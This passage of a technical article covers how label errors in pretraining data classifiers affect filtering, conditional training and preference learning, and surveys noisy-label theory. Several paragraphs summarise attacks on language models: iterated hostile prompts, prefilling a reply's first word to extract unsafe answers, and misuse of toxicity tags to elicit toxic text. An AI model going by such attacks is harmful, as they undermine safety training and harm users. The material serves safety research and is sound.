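log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

Bad text that the classifier misses gets the "good" tag, and the model learns to produce it under that tag. The model still learns words, facts and grammar from wrongly flagged text, but it learns that text as an example of "bad" text. In the trillion-token example, 69% of the text tagged "bad" would be acceptable.

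In the toxicity task, the proportion must have been much higher. Only about 5% of sentences got the "good" tag, which required a toxicity score of 0.00056 or less, so the "bad" tag meant only that a sentence was not among the very safest. By the formula, a kind of toxic sentence that Detoxify always scored as perfectly safe would be about 20 times as common under the "good" tag as in the corpus.

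Unlikelihood training treats sentences above the threshold normally. For each token in a sentence below it, training maximises

α × log(1 − π(token))

which lowers the probability of that token. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Missed text again counts in full, as it does under filtering, but wrongly flagged text does active harm, because training pushes the model away from perfectly good sentences. The penalty is also largest for the words that the model predicts best. With α set to 1, it is 4.6 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 99%, and 0.01 for one to which it gave 1%. In a harmless sentence, the highly predictable words are mostly ordinary grammar and stock phrases, so this is where a false alarm does the most damage.

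Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution by a weight that depends on its score:

log π(x) × exp(R(x) ÷ β)

A model that fits this objective perfectly has a distribution proportional to p(x) × exp(R(x) ÷ β), so the exponential replaces g(x). Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common later stage of training, and Korbak derives the same expression for its target when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. A labelling error in that stage would therefore affect the model's distribution through the same formula.

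The weights limit the effect of a wrong label under this objective. In the toxicity task β was 1, so a sentence that Detoxify scored as certainly toxic still had a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for a clean sentence. An acceptable sentence wrongly flagged as toxic therefore loses less than two-thirds of its weight. But correctly flagged sentences also keep at least 37% of their weight, so even perfect labels can reduce their share of the training signal by a factor of at most about 2.7.

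Advantage-weighted regression weights text by exp((R(x) − V) ÷ β), where V is the model's estimate of the score from the text so far, learned alongside the text itself. A sentence that scores as predicted gets a weight of 1, and one that scores better gets more. Suppose β is 1 and the model predicts a score of −0.8 in the middle of an abusive rant. An insult that Detoxify misses, with a score of 0, gets a weight of exp(0.8), or 2.2. A harmless sentence wrongly scored −0.8 in a calm article, where the model predicts 0, gets a weight of 0.45.

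Errors that the model can predict nearly cancel out. If Detoxify always gives harmless text in some dialect a score of −0.8, V soon approaches −0.8 for that text, and the weight returns to about 1. Unfortunately, the same happens to text that really is toxic when its toxicity is predictable.

### What the comparison found

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and graded them with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, nearly 13 times lower. These scores come from Detoxify, so they don't reflect any toxic text that it consistently fails to detect.

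Even by that measure, the model did not fit its tags perfectly. If it had, the sentences it generated under the "good" tag would have scored no more than 0.00056, but their average score was about twice that. The comparison is rough because Detoxify had labelled single sentences but graded whole samples, and because the model got the tag only at the start of each sample.

Filtering was a strong competitor. It beat conditional training on Python style, where the labels were most reliable, but on that task and on personal information it moved the model's output furthest from that of a much more capable model, which Korbak and colleagues took as a sign of lost ability. The two weighting methods improved the scores only slightly, as the mild weights would suggest. For toxicity and personal information, they also fine-tuned each model on eight language-understanding tests from a collection called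 GLUE. The average results, where higher is better, were as follows:

| Objective | Models trained to avoid toxicity | Models trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

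Unlikelihood training reduced the model's abilities somewhat in the toxicity task but not in the personal-information task, although α was 1 in both. The strict toxicity threshold, again 0.00078, may have contributed, because it probably led training to push the model away from a great many harmless sentences. In the personal-information task, unlikelihood training reduced personal information in the samples only slightly.

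The weighting methods' low scores in the toxicity column are harder to explain by wrong labels, because the weights were so mild. A likelier cause is that Korbak and colleagues trained those two models with batches 16 times as large as the others', so the models received a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. Both methods did much better in the personal-information task, where the batches were the usual size.

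They also tested the models with hostile prompts. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote prompts meant to draw out toxic replies, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The ordinary model's replies to its worst prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.96, while the conditionally trained model's replies to its worst prompt averaged 0.16. The tag helped, but 0.16 is about 145 times that model's average score without a prompt. For every objective, scores were still rising after the tenth round. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts, but a model that had learned its tags poorly would show the same pattern.

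Another weakness of tagging is that, unlike filtering, it leaves the unwanted text available under the other tag. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), which describes two ways of marking text with its toxicity score, warns that people can deliberately use the same marks to make a model produce toxic text. It also says that both methods need a reliable classifier and that inaccurate scores would affect their performance.

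### When removing the right text makes a model worse

The formula predicts what a model will write if it simply continues text like its training data. Developers usually train the model further, and users may then attack it. Three studies suggest that leaving out unwanted text can make a model do worse at that point, even if the labels are right.

Maini and colleagues pretrained models on different versions of a corpus, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken earlier safety training. After all three stages, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on pages with a safety score of 0, the safest level, complied with 43.8%.

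Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The loss of harmless text may also have contributed, since their labeller gave positive scores to many pages that should have scored 0. The comparison does not separate these two effects. Unsafe text that the filter missed is an unlikely cause, because the filter reduced the amount of unsafe text.

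Replacing unsafe text worked much better. Adding language-model rewrites of the moderately unsafe pages, with explanations and context, lowered the figure to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

Tags brought it down to about 8%. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random places in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. Unsafe text that the labeller missed never had the tag, so the search is unlikely to avoid similar text, but it does avoid text like the harmless pages that the labeller flagged. The search always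 discards half of the candidates, so some survive even if all of them are harmful.

Timing also mattered. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only after pretraining, the model complied with about 30% of the harmful requests. Labels used from the start evidently have more lasting effects, and this is presumably true of wrong labels too.

*Beyond Safe Data* uses an invented world of drugs and their effects, in which the right label is known exactly. Text that starts with a drug and names a harmful effect counts as acceptable, since a patient may need to know about side effects. Text that starts with a harmful effect and names a drug that causes it counts as unsafe, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. Small models with 135 million parameters were trained on this text and then trained to refuse unsafe questions.

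Even after filtering removed all the unsafe text and nothing else, the model gave unsafe answers to 30.6% of questions when an attacker supplied the first word or tag of its reply. It had learned that a drug causes heart failure and could work backwards from the effect to the drug. Removing every mention of harmful effects stopped nearly all such answers, but it reduced accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%. In this case, more accurate labelling could not have solved the problem, because the model could infer the dangerous answers from acceptable text.

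A third approach kept the correctly filtered text and inserted a short verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage. It reduced unsafe answers to 7.6% and kept accuracy at 75%. Because the verdict comes after the text, the model learns to predict it, in effect copying the labeller. *Beyond Safe Data* applies the method to real web text, using a 600-million-parameter classifier to supply the verdicts and adding an end-of-text marker after each "unsafe" one. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless passage, the model therefore learns to stop there, and when the classifier misses a harmful passage, the model learns to call it safe and continue.

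Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added unwanted text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another, called steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. They also tried two kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning on good examples and direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. On one set of test prompts, the average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were these:

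| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The first row agrees with the formula, since a corpus with more toxic text gives a more toxic model. In the other rows the order reverses. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent toxicity. A model that rarely encounters a concept tends to store it mixed up with others, so suppressing it also disturbs unrelated abilities. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did distinguish toxic from harmless text slightly better after training on 4chan posts, by about one percentage point on average. However, strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for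 the one trained on 4chan posts.

Missed text may still be harmful despite these results. The hypothetical labeller leaves a corpus with about 0.1% unwanted text, whereas about 10% worked best with steering, and if the labeller has a blind spot, the text it misses might all be of one kind. The developers knowingly chose a large, varied sample of 4chan posts and then trained against it. Nobody has identified the missed text, so later training may not target it. Li and colleagues' result supports keeping some flagged text more than it supports tolerating a poor labeller.

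### Tagging less, or without a classifier

Developers can produce better tags if they don't have to tag the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023, had toxicity tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data, with good results. A developer who tags a twentieth of the corpus can use twenty times as much compute to label each token, for the same total. The model trains on the untagged text in the ordinary way, so that text cannot teach it a wrong tag.

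Some useful tags need no classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten tests as a standard model trained on 240 billion.

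The domain can also be used to steer the model's output. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the output was several times less toxic than ordinary output, according to Detoxify. On common-sense questions given without examples, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address in front, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with 4chan's. Scrambled addresses also worked as training labels, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source.

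A web address almost always identifies a page's source correctly, but it is a crude substitute for a preference label. Under the formula, a model given Wikipedia's address produces the kind of text Wikipedia contains, including errors and occasional vandalism. An abusive comment on a respectable newspaper's site gets the newspaper's tag. Gao and colleagues avoid a classifier's mistakes but accept the variety of text within each site, which may well be a good exchange for some purposes.

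Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, go much further and replace the two tags of conditional training with 844 features of the upcoming text. The reason for conditioning on such a feature, f, is clear from how an ordinary model predicts the next token:

p(next token | context) = sum over f of p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

Suppose the feature f is the source of the text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. A model that isn't given f has to infer it from the context, so a user can shift the prediction by writing a few sentences in the style of Reddit. Supplying f directly removes the need for this inference. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the features enter through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. This model resisted hostile prompts better than similar open models that relied on ordinary prompts or steering.

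The labels for these features are also imperfect. They come from patterns of activity inside another language model, and Castillo and colleagues kept only 16,261 of the 65,536 patterns, partly because many of the others were inconsistent or impossible to interpret. They grouped 7,208 of the patterns they kept into the 844 features. A feature counts as present if any pattern in its group appears in a 128-token segment, so one stray phrase can determine the label for the whole segment.

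Training rewards the model for using a tag only to the extent that the tag helps predict the coming text beyond what the context already provides. Castillo and colleagues spliced together pieces of different documents to make the context less informative and the features more so. Random label errors make the tag less informative, so the model learns to rely on it less. If the labeller assigned tags entirely at random, the model would learn to ignore them. A systematic error can leave the tag just as informative, in which case training rewards the model for learning the labeller's mistake too.

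## Which label errors average out

Wrong labels enter a pretraining pipeline in two places. The teacher model mislabels some of the pages the labeller learns from, and the labeller then mislabels part of the corpus the language model learns from. The theory of learning from noisy labels is mostly about classifiers, so it applies directly to the labeller but only partly to the language model.

The theory uses three probabilities for a text x. Let η(x) be the chance that x is unwanted, which can lie between 0 and 1 because people disagree about some texts. Let m(x) be the chance that x gets the label "acceptable" if it is unwanted, and w(x) the chance that it gets the label "unwanted" if it is acceptable. The chance that x gets the label "unwanted" is then

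η̃(x) = (1 − m(x)) × η(x) + w(x) × (1 − η(x))

With enough noisy labels, a learner can estimate η̃. Whether that helps it to find η depends on how m and w behave. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the standard terms:

- Noise is symmetric if m and w both equal the same constant, r.
- Noise is class-conditional if m and w are constants that may differ.
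- Noise is instance-dependent if m and w vary with the text.

Symmetric and class-conditional errors are random label errors. Instance-dependent errors are systematic.

### One error rate for every text

If every label has the same chance r of being wrong, the formula simplifies to

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2r) × (η − 1/2)

As long as r is below 1/2, both sides have the same sign. A text that is probably unwanted will be labeled "unwanted" more than half the time, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. The errors only weaken the signal. A text with an 80% chance of being unwanted gets that label 74% of the time when r is 0.1, and 56% of the time when r is 0.4.

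A weaker signal takes more data to detect. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define the relative signal strength of a text as the ratio of η̃ − 1/2 to η − 1/2, or zero if the two have opposite signs. Here the ratio is 1 − 2r everywhere. They prove that, in the worst case, the extra error of any method trained on n noisy labels includes a term proportional to √(1/n) divided by this ratio. To keep that term constant, the number of labels has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 2r)²:

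| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed for each correct label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

The FineWeb-Edu developers fitted their labeller to 410,000 labels. By this rule, those labels would be as useful as about 262,000 correct ones if 10% were randomly wrong, and about 16,000 if 40% were. Even 16,000 may be plenty for a small labeller. Random mistakes by the teacher are therefore a minor problem that developers can solve by labelling more pages.

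Zhu and colleagues also prove that the simplest method, training as if every label were right, is close to the best possible in the worst case. They trained a linear classifier this way on the output of a network that had learned, without labels, to represent images, and got the best results to date on CIFAR-N, an image-classification challenge with noisy labels. The FineWeb-Edu labeller has a similar design.

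### A failure with four examples

These guarantees assume that the learner's set of classifiers includes the best one for the noisy labels. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows that learning can fail badly when the set is narrower. The paper is about boosting, which combines simple classifiers in a weighted vote. Many boosting methods choose the weights by minimising a convex loss, a penalty whose graph is bowl-shaped.

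Their data set has four truly positive examples, each described by two numbers. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights a and b, adds the results and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 classifies all four correctly.

Now suppose that a tenth of the labels are randomly flipped. A large a gives the example at (1, 0) a high score, which adds a large loss whenever its label is negative, so training keeps a fairly small. The other three examples then have scores near zero. Raising b improves the score at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it worsens the score of each example at (γ, −γ), so training raises b. With logistic loss and γ = 0.05, the loss is lowest at about a = 2.9 and b = 3.5. The two examples at (γ, −γ) then get a score of 0.05 × (2.9 − 3.5),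 which is just below zero, so the classifier gets both of them, half of the data set, wrong.

More data would not help, because this is the best solution even with unlimited noisy copies of the four examples. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights does not help either. Long and Servedio prove that a data set like this exists for every flip rate between 0 and 1/2 and for a broad class of convex losses.

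In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure of convex potential boosters under random label noise to the restriction to linear classifiers, rather than to the loss or the algorithm. This fits Long and Servedio's own explanation that a more flexible classifier could give every example equally low confidence, so that each error would add the same amount to the loss.

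The result matters here because many corpus labellers are linear. If a two-class labeller is fitted by ordinary linear regression to labels of +1 and −1, random flips multiply the average label of every text by 1 − 2r. This multiplies all the fitted weights by the same factor and leaves every decision unchanged. fastText is also essentially a linear classifier, but it usually trains with a logistic loss, so the theorem does not rule out this kind of failure. But there is no particular reason to think that web pages are arranged like the four examples.

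### Different rates for the two classes

A teacher is unlikely to make both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it has the error rates of the invented labeller in the earlier examples, so it misses 10% of unwanted text and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable text. Then

η̃ = 0.02 + 0.88 × η

A labeller trained on these labels without correction flags a page when η̃ is above 1/2, which happens when η is above 0.545. It therefore passes pages with a 50% to 54.5% chance of being unwanted, which a labeller trained on true labels would flag. Lowering the threshold on η̃ to (1 − m + w) ÷ 2, or 0.46, corrects this.

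Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive this threshold and also give a way to correct the loss itself. Let U be the loss that the labeller's prediction would get if the page were unwanted, and A the loss if it were acceptable. The corrected losses are:

- for a page labelled "unwanted": ((1 − w) × U − m × A) ÷ (1 − m − w)
- for a page labelled "acceptable": ((1 − m) × A − w × U) ÷ (1 − m − w)

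A page that really is unwanted gets the first loss with probability 1 − m and the second with probability m. Before the division, the average is

(1 − m) × ((1 − w)U − mA) + m × ((1 − m)A − wU)
= ((1 − m)(1 − w) − mw) × U = (1 − m − w) × U

The terms in A cancel, and dividing by 1 − m − w leaves U, the loss under the true label. The same steps give an average loss of A for an acceptable page. With enough data, a labeller trained on the corrected loss therefore learns what it would have learned from true labels.

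For the invented rates, the denominator is 0.88. A page labelled "unwanted" has a loss of 1.114U − 0.114A, and one labelled "acceptable" has a loss of 1.023A − 0.023U. These corrections are small, but as m + w approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and both the coefficients and the amount of data needed to average out the errors become huge. On an artificial data set with 40% of the labels wrong, Natarajan and colleagues' methods still reached more than 88% accuracy.

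*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the subtraction can make the corrected loss negative. If a page is labelled "unwanted" and the labeller gives it a 99% chance of being unwanted, the corrected logistic loss for that page is about −0.51. At 99.99% it is about −1.05. The loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the labeller ever more certain of the labels it was given, including the wrong ones.

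Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the correction to any number of classes. They collect the error rates in a transition matrix, T, whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that a text of true class i gets label j. For the invented rates, it is

| | Labelled "unwanted" | Labelled "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly unwanted** | 0.90 | 0.10 |
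| **Truly acceptable** | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, which for two classes gives Natarajan and colleagues' formula. Forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. If the labeller gives a page a 99% chance of being unwanted, forward correction uses T to calculate the chance that such a page would be labelled unwanted, which is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.99, or 89%. It then compares this figure with the noisy label. With forward correction the loss can never be negative, and Patrini and colleagues found that it worked better than backward correction.

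Both methods require T, which for a classifier with the 24 topics of the K2 Team's corpus would mean estimating 552 separate error rates. Patrini and colleagues estimate them from "perfect examples", texts certain to belong to a given class. In the two-class case, η̃ ranges from 0.02 for perfectly acceptable text to 0.90 for perfectly unwanted text, so a learner can calculate both error rates from these extremes. But if the most clearly unwanted text in the sample has only a 95% chance of being unwanted, the highest η̃ is 0.856, and the estimated miss rate is 14.4% when the true rate is 10%. Patrini and colleagues call estimating these rates the bottleneck of their method.

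### Losses that need no correction

Some losses tolerate random flips without any knowledge of the error rates. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, whatever the prediction, its values for all the possible labels add up to the same constant, C. With two classes and a flip rate of r, a prediction whose true loss is L has an average noisy loss of

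(1 − r) × L + r × (C − L) = rC + (1 − 2r) × L

The noise shifts and shrinks the loss but doesn't change the best prediction. This holds for mean absolute error, which for two classes amounts to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label, so its values for the two labels always add up to 1. It doesn't hold for the logistic loss, because the sum varies with the prediction, from 1.39 at 50% to 4.62 at 99%. Ghosh and colleagues extend the result to class-conditional noise, but only if some classifier has zero loss on the true labels, a condition they call restrictive.

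*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes that mean absolute error, one of these losses, is hard to optimise. Its slope almost vanishes when the classifier is confidently wrong, so the classifier learns little from mislabelled pages, but also little from rare kinds of page that it has not yet learned to recognise. This is a poor trade-off for detecting unwanted text, which is rare to begin with.

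The other drawback of symmetric losses is that the classifier's scores don't reveal the probability of each class, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows. Under mean absolute error, the best prediction is that a page has a 100% chance of being unwanted, whether the true chance is 51% or 99%. Most corpus builders want to adjust the threshold later, so they need to tell those two kinds of page apart.

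### Rankings survive, but their measured quality does not

Developers who will choose a threshold anyway mainly need the labeller to rank pages correctly. A common measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unwanted page scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that under class-conditional noise

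measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) ÷ 2

Suppose a share α of the pages labelled "unwanted" are acceptable, and a share β of the pages labelled "acceptable" are unwanted. If α + β is below 1, the labeller with the highest measured AUC also has the highest true AUC, so developers can choose between labellers without knowing the error rates.

The measured AUC can still be very misleading. With the invented rates and a prevalence of 1%, α is 0.69 and β is 0.001, so a labeller with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of only 0.64. On an even mix of unwanted and acceptable text, its measured AUC would be 0.90.

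Balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, is the only other common measure with this immunity. Menon and colleagues give evidence that hardly any other measure has it. F1 does not, so a threshold that maximises F1 on noisy labels, like Rathi and Radford's default, may not be the best threshold for the true labels.

### When the learner memorises its labels

Loss correction can fail even when the matrix T is known exactly. When Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave the method the exact matrix in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, accuracy on two standard image collections rose early in training, then collapsed to the level it would have reached without correction. Researchers had for years attributed the method's disappointing practical results to the difficulty of estimating T.

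The theorems describe what happens on average with unlimited data, but a large network can memorise each label in a finite training set. If an image has only one label and that label is wrong, nothing else in the data contradicts it. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily as they increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten.

Preventing memorisation also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 80% noise, ordinary training reached 62.9% accuracy and standard forward correction 63.3%. Feng and colleagues reached 85.6% by applying forward correction to a linear classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network and training on blends of pairs of images. The same method did worse than ordinary training (61.9% against 69.0%) on Clothing1M, a set of real clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, presumably because the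 frozen network's features did not suit the task. A simple labeller on top of a fixed embedding model can't memorise hundreds of thousands of labels either, but it also depends on how well the embedding model's features suit the task.

Preference data can be used to test these corrections on language models themselves. Learning from pairs of better and worse answers, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), is close to classification, so the same corrections apply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a robust DPO loss that is Natarajan and colleagues' formula with the same flip rate for both labels.

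*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how much harm random label flips do when DPO does not correct for them. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, compared answers to 2,000 prompts from models trained on flipped labels with those from a model trained on the original labels. The models trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the comparisons with a tenth of the labels flipped and 34.5% with three-tenths flipped, where 50% would mean no harm. In theory, flips at these rates leave the best answer unchanged, but with a limited number of pairs they did considerable harm.

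That paper's remedy gives less weight to pairs whose labels look wrong, which raised the average win rate to 54.1%. It doesn't reverse the suspect labels, because at most half of the pairs it flags have been flipped. *PLC-DPO* (2026) partly reverses them and did about as well, at 54.0%. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, its estimate of which ones were wrong had an AUC of 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5.

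Both methods beat the model trained on the original labels even when nobody had flipped any. Those labels may already have been noisy. *PLC-DPO* reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 unaltered pairs. Some of these disagreements are probably the reward model's mistakes, and others involve pairs on which reasonable people would differ.

### Errors that depend on the text

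All the corrections so far rely on the error rate being the same throughout a class, which it rarely is. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. A teacher model will likewise mislabel sarcasm more often than encyclopaedia entries.

When m and w vary with the text, the noisy labels no longer determine the true ones. Suppose that the teacher labels 30% of the posts in some online dialect "unwanted". At least three explanations fit:

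| Posts that are truly unwanted | Share of those missed | Share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged | Posts labelled "unwanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% | 30% |

The teacher is biased against the dialect in the first case, perfect in the second, and far too lenient in the third. The labels look the same in all three, and another million of them would only make the estimate of the 30% share more precise. For each kind of text, the learner has one observed number, η̃, and three unknowns.

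Even constant error rates cannot be recovered without some assumption about the data (*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, 2026). When errors depend on the text, the usual assumptions are not enough. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the average noise rate. The floor remains even if the data include perfect examples of each class. They conclude that a learner needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

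Zhu and colleagues trace the unavoidable error to texts where most labels are wrong. If these make up 2% of the corpus, then in the worst case no method can guarantee less than about 1% extra error, because on those texts it may do no better than guessing. A method that ignores the noise guarantees at most roughly 2% extra error, plus a term that shrinks with more data. On the other 98% of texts, the errors average out, although slowly where the signal is weak.

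### What can still be proved

Most positive results on text-dependent errors assume that m(x) + w(x) is below 1 for every text, so that each label carries some information about its own text, not just about texts in general. This assumption alone is not enough, because all three explanations in the dialect example can satisfy it.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gets a stronger result by also assuming that, for each text, both kinds of mistake are equally likely. If their shared rate f(x) is below 1/2, then η̃ − 1/2 equals (1 − 2f(x)) × (η − 1/2), and the best classifier is again unchanged. The error rate could be 1% on encyclopaedia articles and 45% on slang, and most labels for each kind of text would still be right.

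This result holds only for a threshold of 1/2. At other thresholds, even errors that are equally likely in both classes can cause every page in one style of writing to be flagged. Suppose the developers are cautious and want to flag every page with more than a 10% chance of being unwanted. By Menon and colleagues' formula, the matching threshold on η̃ is 0.1 + 0.8 × f(x). That is 0.108 for encyclopaedia articles with an error rate of 1%, and 0.34 for slang with an error rate of 30%. If the developers use 0.108 throughout, they will flag every page of slang, however harmless, because η̃ is always at least 0.3 for slang. If they use 0.34 throughout, they will pass encyclopaedia articles with up to a 34% chance of being unwanted.

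Label errors can also leave rankings intact if they are most common on borderline texts and become rarer as a text gets more clearly acceptable or unwanted. Menon and colleagues prove this under a few further conditions. Many real errors may fit this pattern. For instance, most of the pages that the FineWeb-Edu labeller wrongly kept were just below the cutoff. But the theorem doesn't cover confident mistakes about plainly harmless pages, such as when the small model detected self-harm in a joke about the sun.

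More labels per text can also help, provided their errors are independent. *InstanT* (2023) gives a proof that three informative noisy labels per text are enough to determine the text's label error rates, but two are not. Asking the same teacher three times is unlikely to produce independent errors, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes, and even different models may share some.

Recent methods replace the missing information with assumptions about structure. *MIND* (2026) deals with labels made by other models. It treats each error as the product of a few basic error patterns and proves that a learner can recover them if its internal features satisfy a certain condition. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each preference pair. Its loss ignores pairs whose estimated probability is 50% and can reverse pairs whose estimate is higher. Both methods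 may work well when their assumptions hold, but noisy labels alone aren't enough to confirm those assumptions.

### A labeller that repeats its mistakes

A labeller with fixed weights and a fixed threshold always gives the same text the same label, so its m(x) and w(x) are always 0 or 1. If it misses a veiled threat, then for that text m(x) is 1, and η̃(x) and the signal strength are both 0. Labelling a thousand more copies of the text would produce the same "acceptable" label each time.

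Language models used as labellers show a similar pattern. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared ten rounds of random label errors with ten rounds of errors based on a language model's judgements. The random errors were spread evenly over the items in each class, while the model-based errors repeatedly fell on the same items.

The errors that survive training are the ones the learner can predict from the text. Even a completely consistent error can average out if the learner doesn't pick up the rule behind it. For example, if a labeller gave the wrong answer whenever the number of characters in a text was divisible by ten, hardly any learner would pick up the rule, so the mistakes would act like random flips at a rate of 10%. But a good language model can predict a labeller's consistent errors on a dialect or a tone of voice, and a larger model can probably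 predict more of them than a small one.

The difference between random and consistent errors matters at both places where errors enter the pipeline. If the teacher makes random mistakes, a simple labeller averages them out and may be more accurate than the individual labels it learned from. If the teacher consistently mislabels sarcasm, the labeller learns to mislabel it too, to the extent that its features can detect sarcasm.

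### Why a language model gets less benefit from averaging

If a tenth of the labels for some kind of text are randomly wrong, a classifier trained on them can still learn the majority label, and with enough data it makes no extra mistakes. A language model doesn't learn only the majority case, because its training objective rewards it for producing each kind of text as often as it appears in the training text.

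Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper describes noisy classes in a form that suits this case. When the errors are random, both piles of text are mixtures:

passed text = (1 − β) × acceptable text + β × unwanted text
flagged text = (1 − α) × unwanted text + α × acceptable text

A model trained on the text that passes the filter learns the first mixture. For the invented labeller, β is about 0.1%, so about 0.1% of what the model writes will be unwanted. More data will bring the model closer to that figure, not to zero, because filtering dilutes random misses but they don't cancel out.

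In principle, developers could cancel them by solving the two equations for acceptable text. With the invented rates, the result is

acceptable text = 1.0033 × passed text − 0.0033 × flagged text

This is the same corrected loss, applied to a language model. The developers would train on the passed text as usual and also push the model very slightly away from the flagged text. The subtracted term again has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering the loss by making flagged text less and less probable. The developers would also need good estimates of α and β.

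The subtraction works only if the labeller's misses are random, because it assumes that the unwanted text in the passed pages resembles the unwanted text in the flagged pages. If the labeller passes every veiled threat, the flagged pages contain none, so the subtraction leaves the threats in place.

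## Combining several imperfect labellers

A labeller that marks every veiled threat as acceptable will not reveal the error in its own labels. If a second labeller flags some of those threats, developers have a disagreement to investigate. With three labellers, they can estimate how accurate each one is without any true labels. This estimate is reliable only if the labellers make mistakes independently, and labellers that learned from language models often do not.

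### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The original problem came from medicine, where several observers assess the same patients and nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority opinion. It calculates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. An observer who often disagrees with the rest gets a high estimated error rate and has little influence on the final answers.

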